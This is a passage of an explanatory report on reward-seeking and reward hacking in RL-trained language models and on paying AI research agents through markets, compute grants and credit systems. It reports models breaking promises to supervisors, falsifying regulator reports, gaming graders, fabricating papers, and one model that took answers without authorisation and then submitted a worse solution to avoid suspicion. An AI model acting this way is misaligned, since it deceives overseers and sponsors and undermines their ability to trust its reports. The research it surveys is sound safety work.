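In reinforcement learning, a model can improve without learning that a grader scores its attempts. It can also learn to infer what the grader rewards and then do that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. An OpenAI model from late in a training run reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

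Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward without seeking it, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model that is trying to help its user.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on about 9,200 invented documents each, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python code) and users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

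The design needs the opposing authority because in early experiments, where the documents described only one authority, models guessed what the others would want. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test and act accordingly.

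They applied the method to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, so it was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

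A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

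| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a chance of 87% is odds of 6.7 to 1. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds for their coding results because a difference in percentages can hide a large effect when a behaviour is very rare or very common.

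The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Its behavior changed more when it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. If checking works the same way, a sponsor could get careful checks from such a model by convincing it that careful checks score well. But the model might check carelessly in any job where it believed that only finished work counted.

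*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes a second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. As in the first test, the model's beliefs about the grader made little difference early in training and a large difference later.

They also tried the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of the same model to reward-hack. The difference between that model's two copies averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.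 Another of Redwood's reward hackers, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fitted Redwood's view that it had not learned to reward-hack as deeply.

These checks make it likely that the method measures what it is supposed to, at least on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to other work, and they can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority. Results from a run without safety training also don't show how the o3 that customers used would behave.

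The rise during training may also be specific to some models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study by comparing published versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. One course project is not strong evidence against the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it. Because the models, data and code are public, other researchers can look for the reason, which they can't easily do with o3.

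If a model learned from a flawed score to skip checks and now does so without considering any grader, the method would miss this habit. So would the comparison that Wang and Huang suggest for estimating λ.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually correct a bad shortcut by training the model on more varied tasks, including some where the shortcut fails. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly infers what each grader rewards scores well on all of them.

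A wider variety of tasks could even make the problem worse. Suppose a developer can run 1,200 training attempts, and a model needs 100 attempts at one kind of task to learn a good method for it. If the attempts are split evenly among five kinds of task, each gets 240, and the model learns all five methods. With 60 kinds, each gets only 20, and the model learns none. But if working out what the grader rewards is a skill that carries over between kinds of task, the model can practise it in all 1,200 attempts in either case.

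*Physics of RL*, a post on an AI safety forum, develops this idea mathematically. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two types, those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and assumes that the AI gets better at each type with practice. If there is only one kind of task, reward-seeking can win either by starting ahead when the direct approach improves too slowly to catch up, or by starting level and improving faster. Adding more kinds of task has an effect like faster learning for any skill that transfers between them. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that it scores higher on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills do.

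The outcome depends on those conditions, which the post's author had not tested on a language model. The author also calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including that practice at the direct approach never helps a reward-seeker. A reader objected in the comments that the model leaves out the effort that skill takes. If a reward-seeker needs the same task-specific skill as everyone else to score well, reasoning about the grader adds effort without adding reward, and training should not favour it. The author proposes to settle such questions by building small models with known differences in skill and measuring how training changes them.

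Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives the argument stronger support. It introduces a formal way to break down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and verifies it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. The paper's tests show that the framework accounts for changes in traits, but not that variety caused the rise in reward-seeking in o3. Showing that would require training the same model on narrow and varied sets of tasks with equal computation.

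Traits can also spread without helping the model to score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, *w* is the weight that selection gives the attempt, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half of a model's reports end with "all results checked", and these reports have an average weight of 0.7, while the others have 0.5. The covariance is 0.05 and the average weight is 0.6, so the phrase spreads from 50% of reports to 58%. This can happen even if the phrase did not cause the higher scores, since it may have been more common in reports that were better for other reasons.

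Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. A group of agents could therefore come to claim more often that they had done checks, without doing more of them. Real care could spread the same way if careful attempts happened to score better, even if nobody measured care.

Flawed scoring rules reward misbehavior more directly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained models in four games that each had a loophole, without telling the models to exploit it. In one game the score was a poor proxy for the real goal, and in another the model evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. The self-evaluation game most closely resembles payment schemes in which agents estimate their own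 contributions. An agent with fixed parameters might estimate its contribution honestly, but training it on the resulting payments would reward inflated estimates.

### Encouragement and larger budgets

Much less evidence exists on agents whose parameters stay fixed while they work for pay. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sets three conditions for a real incentive. First, the operator must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it when deciding what to do. Second, it must depend on verified results. Third, it must change what the agent can do or gain. By this standard, neither a motivating sentence in a prompt nor a bonus that depends on the agent's own claim of success is an incentive.

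Su tested two language models on 60 tasks with verifiable results, in 240 runs. Persuasive wording about incentives had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). Giving the agents more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

The first result does not rule out a small effect, which would be easy to miss in 240 runs divided among several conditions. The second does not show that the agents wanted the resources, because a model with more time to think can solve harder problems whether or not it has a record of how it earned that time. The experiment is still relevant to payment in compute, where the score affects results because it determines which agents have the compute to work.

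The extra resources were also expensive. At the original cost of 1 unit per attempt and 60% success, each success costs 1.7 units, compared with 4.8 after the increase. Spending more lowers the cost per success only if fewer than 21% of attempts (1 in 4.8) would otherwise succeed. But a sponsor who loses a lot from each failure should compare the extra cost with the losses it prevents. The increase adds 0.4 successes per attempt for 3.8 extra units, so it is worthwhile whenever avoiding one failure is worth more than 9.5 units.

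Hua and colleagues' monster game seems to contradict the first result, because negotiated payments moved language-model agents toward support work in that game. One explanation is that an agent that learns a colleague will pay for protection also learns that protection is useful, and a plain instruction might have the same effect. An experiment could separate the effect of this information from the effect of the money by telling every agent exactly how valuable a check is and varying only the fee. If a fee of $50 produced no more careful checks than a fee of $1, the agents would be responding to the information and not to the money.

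Su also reports that, in a simulation, a full system of incentives cut the rate of gaming from 33% to 12%. In Su's mathematical model, an agent whose work nobody verifies always claims success if a bonus depends on the claim. Results that follow from programmed responses can help compare payment rules, but they are not evidence that language models respond that way. All 60 tasks in the real experiment had verifiable results, so the experiment left out the kind of work that is hardest to pay for.

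### Gaming when work is hard to check

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that models reward-hacked without being told to in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% on narrowly specified ones. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the difficulty of checking may explain only part of this gap. Reward hacking also has to be detected to be counted, so if detection is worse on open-ended tasks, as seems likely, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

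Models that often game their scores may still be good at open-ended work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. Gaming and real improvement both raise scores, so a sponsor who sees only the score cannot tell how much of a rise to pay for.

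More capable models may also game a metric in ways that the score does not reveal. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A sponsor who investigated only unusually high scores would have missed this, and the record of what the model opened would have been much more useful for detecting it than the result.

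Models sometimes consider a grader without showing it in their written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone is harmless, but an operator can learn less from an agent's explanations if they leave it out.

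### AI reviewers as the metric

When no program can check a result, a sponsor may ask an AI reviewer to score it and use that score as the attribution metric. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) provides some evidence in favour of this. It compared an AI reviewer with people who had reviewed papers for a machine-learning conference. The AI's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score, while the scores of two randomly chosen human reviewers had a correlation of 0.14 with each other.

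This comparison favours the AI because an average of several reviewers is less noisy than a single one. If any two people's scores correlate at 0.14, one person's scores should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others. By that calculation the AI was slightly worse than a typical human reviewer, though today's models are far more capable than the one tested. As in the Italian experiments, human reviewers agreed so little that an AI reviewer could match them and still be a poor basis for dividing $10,000.

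Agreement on ordinary papers also does not show what happens once authors write for the reviewer. Two studies in June 2026 found that rewording papers without adding new science raised their scores from AI reviewers. *BadScientist* (2025) had an AI agent write papers with fabricated results. AI reviewers often scored these highly enough for acceptance, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity. A sponsor could quite easily handle the flagged papers by withholding payment whenever a reviewer raises such a concern, whatever the overall score, but this would not help with fabrications that reviewers miss.

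These findings fit the assumption in the author and reviewer game that superficial review rewards writing for acceptance. Rewording can also waste effort. Suppose four agents each score 6 and share $10,000 in proportion to their scores, so each gets $2,500. If one raises its score to 7 by rewording, it gets $2,800 and the others get $2,400 each. If the other three then do the same, each agent gets $2,500 again, and the sponsor has gained nothing.

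A single AI reviewer may be easier to exploit than a varied group of people. Human reviewers have different tastes, so flattering one may annoy another. If the same model reviews every submission, an owner who discovers what it scores highly can use that knowledge every time. Adding other AI reviewers would help only to the extent that they reward different things.

Better evidence may be more useful than more reviewers. In one audit, an AI system detected 53.7% of problems from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when it also had records of the workflow behind the manuscript, so it missed 60% fewer problems. That could be enough to make honest work pay better than fabrication. Suppose that a result earns $1,000 if it passes the audit, that an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and that a fabricated result earns nothing if the audit catches it. On average, honest work earns $300, while fabrication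 earns $463 if the auditor has only the manuscript and $185 if it also has the records.

Even with the records, nearly one problem in five went undetected, so a larger prize or a lower chance of honest success could make fabrication profitable again. A payment scheme must also allow for false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 results are bad, an auditor that catches 81.5% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 82 bad results and 45 good ones. Withholding payment for every flagged result would punish many honest agents, so a flag should lead to a rerun or a human review. The records must also come from the system that runs the agents, not from the agents themselves. Such records could especially help the checker and the maintainer, whose work a final report may barely mention.

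### Agents that expect to be hired again

Laboratory tasks usually end after one session, so the agent has no reputation to protect and its owner has no next contract to lose. In a lasting relationship, the prospect of future work can make careful work profitable. Suppose an owner earns $100 from each careful job and $150 from each careless one, because checks cost $50. The sponsor discovers carelessness with probability *q* and then stops hiring the agent. Otherwise, the chance of another job is δ. The owner does better by being careful every time if

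δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 2*q*)

If the sponsor always discovers carelessness, a one-in-three chance of another job is enough to deter it. If the sponsor discovers only half of the cases, the chance must be at least 50%, and if it discovers a tenth, at least 83%. Work that is hard to check therefore needs a longer relationship. Su proves a similar result, that an agent can value the future less and still keep making an effort if verification is stronger or the bonus is larger. Su also argues that operators can influence how much an agent values the future by letting it keep its identity and memory.

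Nobody can observe this mechanism in a test with one session per task. Su's experiment with real models did not test it either, because the parts that depend on a continuing relationship appear only in the theory and the simulation. The calculation also assumes that an agent can't return under a new name. If a new identity is free, the owner loses little when a contract ends, and the prospect of future work no longer discourages carelessness.

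A lasting relationship can also make gaming worse. Over hundreds of jobs, an agent with memory, or an owner who reads its results, can learn which checks the sponsor actually performs. Owners can change models or instructions whenever a competitor earns more, and a sponsor may grow less careful after months without trouble. Laboratory experiments could therefore overstate or understate the rate of gaming in such a market. A more informative experiment would pay the same agents and owners real money for several months, keep some of the sponsor's checks secret, and measure whether quality falls on the work that owners have learned nobody inspects.

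## Agent markets and automated research systems in use

AI agents already spend real money, mostly on small purchases of data, computing power and software tools. Researchers have built systems that divide compute or credit among agents doing research. These systems are too new, and mostly too small, to show whether paying for careful work produces more of it, but we can see what their designers chose to count.

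### Payments between machines

The best-documented payment system is x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program sends back a signed authorisation to pay. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the authorisation, records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. A developer can put digital dollars in an agent's wallet and let the agent buy what it needs without asking for approval each time.

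Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, counted more than 138 million payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025 (reported in Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). More than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents.

The sums involved are much less impressive. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the rival company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains, or about 26 cents each. Hodge then removed payments that looked unlike ordinary commerce and estimated how much of the rest came from AI agents:

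| Payments since May 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| All payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million |
| Without self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million |
| Plausibly from agents (7.5% of the remainder) | $1.9 million |
| From agents by a stricter test (0.6% of the remainder) | $0.15 million |

The range is wide because a scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent. The looser test counts any payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller. Hodge concedes that the stricter test may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price. For example, an agent that sent every result to the same testing service would look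 like a script.

Other estimates also fall when checked, though they are hard to compare because they use different periods and filters. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives a reported total of $24 million, of which $3 million appeared on blockchains. After an analyst removed wallets that traded with themselves or passed funds in a circle, $1.6 million remained. Visa puts the adjusted total since the launch at $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments, or about 14 cents each.

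The count of payments is a particularly poor measure of value because raising it costs so little. The facilitator covers the fee, so an owner can pass the same dollar between two wallets a thousand times and still have the dollar. A buyer can also pay for $10 of data in one payment or in a thousand. Speculation also raises the count. The launch of a token called PING caused a sharp rise in x402 payments, according to crypto.news. By early 2026, payments of more than $1 made up about 95% of the value. If, for example, 990 of every thousand payments were for 1 cent and the other ten were for $20, the 1-cent payments would make up 99% of the count but only about 5% of the value.

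Even a genuine payment shows only what a buyer agreed to pay before using the service. Agents can already buy automated security checks of software, so at least one kind of checking has a market price. But a seller who charges a fixed fee per check earns the same for careless work as for careful work, unless buyers can tell the difference and switch sellers. Repeat purchases from the same seller would be better evidence of quality. Chainalysis found that about 90% of the active wallets it examined received another deposit within 30 days, which shows that developers keep funding their agents but not that they are satisfied with any one seller.

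Payment records also do little to prevent identity splitting. Owners can use a public registry to declare which agents are theirs, but Hodge notes that most don't and that nobody verifies the declarations. A sponsor who relied on the blockchain alone could not tell whether ten suppliers belonged to one person.

### Counting use and finished tasks

People inflate usage counts even when they are not selling anything. In 2026, according to news reports, some Amazon employees ran agent tasks just to climb a leaderboard of AI use. Filters like Hodge's would not have corrected that count, because agents really did carry out the tasks, even though nobody needed the results.

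A laboratory gets closer to measuring value by tracking how often its agents complete, without help, the research tasks that its scientists give them. This success rate does not divide credit, but a sponsor who paid agents per completed task would overlook the same things the rate omits, such as the time people spend checking results. Suppose the rate doubles from 25% to 50%, each success saves a researcher three hours, and someone has to spend an hour checking each attempt. At 25%, a hundred attempts save 75 hours but take 100 hours to check, for a net loss of 25 hours. At 50%, they save 150 hours, for a net gain of 50. If each check took only ten minutes, the agents would be worth using at either rate. Making checks quicker can therefore add as much value as raising the success rate, but that improvement would not show up in the rate.

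The rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate will understate the improvement. A researcher who is good at breaking a vague problem into tasks an agent can finish will raise the rate, but the agent's record will show only the finished tasks.

### Compute grants in Research City

Research City, an automated research system, allocates compute before the work starts, so it does not have to divide credit for a finished result. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) built it at the Canadian company Transformer Lab and describe it in *A Society of Researchers*. A few hundred long-lived agents act as principal investigators, or heads of research groups. Each one that wins funding directs about a hundred other agents. About ten thousand agents have done research in the system so far.

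A person called the mayor controls the total supply of compute, decides which topics to fund and sets the instructions for the judges, but does not assign work. Money moves through calls for proposals, in four steps:

1. The mayor issues a call with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which laboratories receive it.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories writes a proposal or declines. To decline, it must write a document arguing against doing the work, which the system keeps.
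3. Three AI judges score each proposal independently. One considers whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bold bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants of compute until the budget runs out.

The recorded refusals preserve judgement that a count of papers would miss. If several investigators explain why an experiment can't work, the mayor can cancel or rewrite the call. But Asaria and colleagues describe no reward for a refusal that turns out to be right. The investigators' reputations depend on successful projects, so an investigator that talked the mayor out of ten bad experiments would have a weaker record than one that ran a single good experiment.

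Replication gets more direct support from investigators in the role of skeptics, which apply for compute to replicate or refute other laboratories' results. They never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. As with a registered report, the decision to fund comes before the result, so a skeptic loses no compute by finding that a claim fails. It may still lose reputation, depending on whether the system records a well-executed negative result as a success, which Asaria and colleagues have left open.

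Reputation creates another problem if judges can see it, because early winners may keep winning regardless of merit. The design therefore combines visible reputation with a lottery among proposals near the funding line, much like the Swiss foundation's. Asaria and colleagues do not report having run such a lottery.

The judges may be less diverse than their questions suggest. The method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale. If their scores are also that close on individual proposals, using both in effect counts the same opinion twice. The boldness judge's average was about 12 points lower. If that gap were the same for every proposal, it would not change a ranking based on the average of the three scores, but it would matter if the mayor set a minimum score.

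Laboratories have submitted about 150 proposals, and a few dozen have become projects. The mayor began with one broad aim, to improve language model pretraining, and the laboratories converged on growing a large model from a smaller trained one. One of the first papers reported a small gain but left open whether the compute used to train the small model should count. Another laboratory had found that the answer to such a question could reverse the conclusion about compute efficiency.

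In response to a later call, a laboratory with no stake in the earlier results proposed to rebuild the experiment and count the small model's training compute toward the large model's total. It found more than twice the advantage reported in the first paper. The grown model reached 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the same model trained from scratch. Growing the model took about 30% less compute than reaching the same perplexity from scratch would.

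The laboratory ran each version three times from different random starts. The differences among the runs from scratch were nearly a hundred times smaller than the gap between the methods, so chance in the starting point can't explain the gap. But all the runs used the same data and code, so a fault in either, such as leaked test questions, would recur in every run. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all reach the same answer, and the mayor has issued a call to settle the matter.

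This sequence shows how compute grants can support work that might go unrewarded if laboratories were paid for their share of the final result. The first paper contributed a question, and a replication produced the largest reported gain. Under an attribution metric, someone would have to decide how much of the 30% belonged to the laboratory that asked about the cost. Research City instead funds the next project that looks worthwhile, without dividing the credit. However, the laboratory that framed the question receives nothing extra for it unless its paper improves its chances in later calls.

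There is still little evidence for the system itself. No outside experts have reviewed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues have not compared Research City with other ways of organising the same agents at equal compute. They do cite an earlier experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better findings than independent agents on the same budget. Until someone runs such a comparison at scale, we can't tell whether the skeptics and grants helped, or whether thousands of agents under one central planner would have found the same saving. Asaria and colleagues have not yet issued a call for better tools, so the results do not show whether anyone would get funding to maintain them.

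Research City has had one serious failure of attribution. The system kept the agents' identities separate but let them see each other's jobs. One agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The agent may have been confused rather than dishonest, but a payment based on its report would still have gone to the wrong laboratory. A log of who started each run would have exposed the mistake.

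### Task credit in Clarus and paid reproduction in MACC

*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure through which agents with different owners can find each other, run a research project together and divide credit for the finished work. The system splits a project into six phases, from exploring a question to writing the paper, and splits each phase into tasks. Agents declare what they expect to contribute, and an auditor later compares the declarations with the output. The agents then settle their shares of the credit by voting, by taking turns or through an arbitrator. An option that uses fewer resources bases shares on the number of declarations or the tasks covered.

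In the one run that Guo and colleagues report, eight agents completed a 30-task project to write a paper about a new benchmark. Author order followed the final credit. During the experiments, an audit agent gave one task a score of zero because the evidence was insufficient and the origin of some components was unclear. The system then rewrote its plan for that phase without waiting for a person.

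Audits like this show why task counts can mislead. Repairing the experiment added tasks, so an agent paid per task could have earned more because its first attempt failed. If a colleague had noticed the problem beforehand, there would have been fewer tasks and everyone would have earned less. Guo and colleagues accept that task counts, output counts and automated scores do not fully measure a contribution. They say such counts can miss framing, novelty, repair work and coordination, and they want credit records to support human judgement about authorship, not replace it.

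Detailed records also create work. The run logged 589 events, including 181 about credit and only 97 about tasks. Software can store most of these records easily, but someone still has to interpret them if agents disagree about their shares.

Credit in Clarus also affects an agent's chances of joining future teams, and one setting lowers the standing of agents whose work draws warnings from the auditor. This could make agents more careful, but it could also lead owners to keep their agents away from difficult experiments to protect their records. The single run can't show which would happen. Guo and colleagues present the run as an illustration of how the parts fit together, and say that collusion, false claims and identity splitting remain unsolved.

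*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes paying for replication directly, but reports no experiments. In the proposed competition, agents with different owners would analyse the same data and post their models and settings on a shared board. When one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, both would earn a reward. The original agent would therefore have a reason to document its work properly, which it would not have if only the replicator were paid.

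But the replicator earns this reward only if it succeeds. Suppose it gets $100 for a successful reproduction and can choose between a result with a 95% chance of holding up and one with a 30% chance. It expects to earn $95 from the first and $30 from the second, even though others would learn more from the second check. The reward also requires that nothing else change, so in the group of four agents, anyone who reran the experiment with the leaked test questions would find the same 9% saving and earn the reward. The checker, who removed the questions and found 4%, would have failed to reproduce the result. A sponsor could avoid both problems by paying for well-designed checks whatever the result, which is closer to what Research City does.

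Oyama and colleagues warn that an original agent and a replicator could collude, or that agents could submit fabricated results in bulk. If the original agent and the replicator have the same owner, that owner can collect both rewards without anyone else looking at the result. The sponsor could reduce this risk by choosing the replicator at random from agents with other owners, but that again requires knowing who owns each agent.

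### A proposed market for science

Tomašev and colleagues go much further in their proposal for a market in AI-run science. They argue that agents can generate hypotheses for almost nothing, but testing them is often expensive because it requires laboratories, scarce materials or patients. The cost of developing an approved drug, for example, has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation. If nothing else changes, more ideas will mean longer waits for laboratory tests.

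Agents in this market would have to weigh an experiment's potential results against its cost. They could use simulations to discard weak ideas, but simulations should not count as equivalent to real tests. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents are good at finding simulator flaws that let them earn the reward without solving the real problem. Paying for simulated success would therefore invite reward hacking, but paying only for physical results would leave much useful preparation unrewarded.

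The proposal would trace credit through a record of use. It also includes retroactive funding, payment for negative results, and stakes (deposits that suppliers forfeit if they provide bad data). Nobody has built this market yet, so we can only reason about how these parts might work.

Retroactive funding would help the maintainer. After a year, the sponsor could see that three other groups depended on the shared code, which may not have been clear after the first month. But the maintainer needs compute before then, so someone has to advance it and bear the risk. If a repair costs $100 and has a one-in-four chance of earning a reward, the reward must be more than $400 to attract an investor, even before interest. Waiting also does not help the sponsor value the care that prevented an error.

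Negative results are difficult to sell because advertising one can reveal it. An agent that offers a negative result about a particular change to a training procedure has already told buyers that the change failed. It could instead sell access to an archive of failures, or charge a fee to check a buyer's plan against them. Suppose an experiment costs $500 and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of trying it. Each group should be willing to pay up to $50 to learn the result in advance, so selling it to all ten could recover the $500. A sponsor who funds all ten groups would do better to pay for the result once and give it to everyone.

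Stakes could make sellers more careful, but they may have to be large. Suppose a dataset sells for $100 and costs $60 to produce properly or $10 to fake. Buyers detect 20% of fakes and wrongly reject 2% of good datasets. If sellers forfeit a stake of *S* dollars when a dataset is rejected, an honest seller earns 40 − 0.02*S* on average and a dishonest one earns 90 − 0.2*S*. The honest seller earns more only if *S* is above about $278, almost three times the price. Large owners could afford that more easily than small ones. Giving forfeited stakes to whoever found the fault would also pay for checking, but once stakes had deterred most fraud, checkers would find few faults and earn little.

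### Floods of cheap submissions

Any scheme that asks agents to apply for money has to manage the number of applications. One small call in Research City drew almost a hundred proposals. Human scientists limit how many proposals they write because each takes weeks, whereas an agent can write one for very little money. Asaria and colleagues treat the volume of proposals as an unsolved problem and suggest a charge for each application, a limit per laboratory or a quick first screening.

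Reading the extra proposals may be affordable when the judges are AI models. The bigger problem is that a laboratory can submit many versions of one idea and benefit when random error inflates one version's score. If scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions will score about 9 points too high on average. That version would usually outscore a single proposal that was really 5 points better. The advantage shrinks if the judges make the same error on every version, or if the system groups similar proposals together.

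A flat application fee would discourage this, but it would burden small projects, such as checks, the most. If one application in ten succeeds and each costs $5, a laboratory pays $50 in fees for every grant it wins. That is 1% of a $5,000 experiment but half of a $100 replication. A fee proportional to the amount requested would avoid this. A limit on applications per laboratory would work in Research City, where the mayor creates the laboratories, but in an open market an owner could get around it by registering more laboratories.

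Floods can also help people whose own submissions have not changed. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, start from the observation that large AI conferences accept a fairly constant share of papers. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, the acceptance rate averaged 25.5% from 2021 to 2025 and barely moved, even as submissions grew rapidly. If someone submits many fake papers and reviewers reject them all, a conference that keeps its rate constant has to accept more of the genuine ones. The acceptance rate for genuine papers becomes

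α × (1 + *N*<sub>a</sub>/*N*<sub>h</sub>)

Here α is the conference's usual acceptance rate, *N*<sub>a</sub> is the number of fake papers and *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of genuine ones. If α is 25%, adding 500 fake papers to 1,000 genuine ones raises the genuine papers' chance of acceptance to 37.5%.

Shan and colleagues had agents write one paper, register an account and submit the paper, which showed that the first steps are feasible. They then withdrew it. They do not report that anyone has flooded a conference in this way. The incentive to do so may be weaker than they suggest, because the benefit goes to every genuine author. By their figures, a fake costs about $3 to write and submit. At a conference with 20,000 genuine papers, raising the acceptance rate from 25% to 30% would take 4,000 fakes and roughly $13,000. Someone who had submitted ten typical papers would gain half an acceptance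 on average. At a conference with 1,000 genuine papers, the same increase would cost only about $700, so smaller conferences look more vulnerable. So do conferences where a large group of authors could share the cost.

Software that detects AI-written text would be a weak defence, since it wrongly flags some honest authors' work and other authors can learn to evade it. Shan and colleagues prefer rule changes, including submission fees, which one major conference introduced for 2026. Their most direct remedy is for a conference to decide roughly how many papers it will accept before it knows how many it will receive. Submitting fake papers would then no longer improve anyone's chances, though reviewers would still have to read any that were submitted, and in a strong year the conference would reject good work.

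Research City already has this protection, because each call's budget stays the same however many proposals arrive. A sponsor who promised to fund a quarter of all applications would recreate the conferences' weakness. Rewarding checkers for the share of submissions they reject would be even riskier, since a checker's owner could submit obvious fakes for it to reject.

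## A payment scheme for an automated research group, worked through

Nobody has yet given the same AI agents the same compute under two payment schemes and compared the research they produced. Any judgement about which scheme would work better is therefore an inference from mathematical models, studies of scientists and narrower experiments on AI. The group below and its numbers are hypothetical.

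The research group has a proposer, an experimenter, a replicator, a reviewer and a tool maintainer. Each cycle, a sponsor hands out 100 units of compute credit, which an agent can use for its next round of work or its owner can sell. Under pure attribution, the sponsor divides all 100 units using a metric that counts new positive results. Suppose the proposer gets 50 units, the experimenter 40, the reviewer and the maintainer 5 each, and the replicator none.

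The alternative scheme divides the budget four ways. Each role gets 8 guaranteed units, or 40 in all. Another 30 are split according to the same metric, but no agent can receive more than 12. A panel divides 20 after reading the agents' accounts of their work, in which every claim must link to evidence. The last 10 pay for audits and replications that the sponsor chooses.

| | Pure attribution | Guaranteed | Capped attribution | Panel | Audits and replications | Total under the mix |
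|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 50 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Experimenter | 40 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 23 |
| Replicator | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Reviewer | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Maintainer | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Outside auditor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The cap limits the proposer to half of the 30 attribution units, or 15, so the proposer loses 3. The sponsor gives one each to the replicator, the reviewer and the maintainer.

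### The evidence for each part

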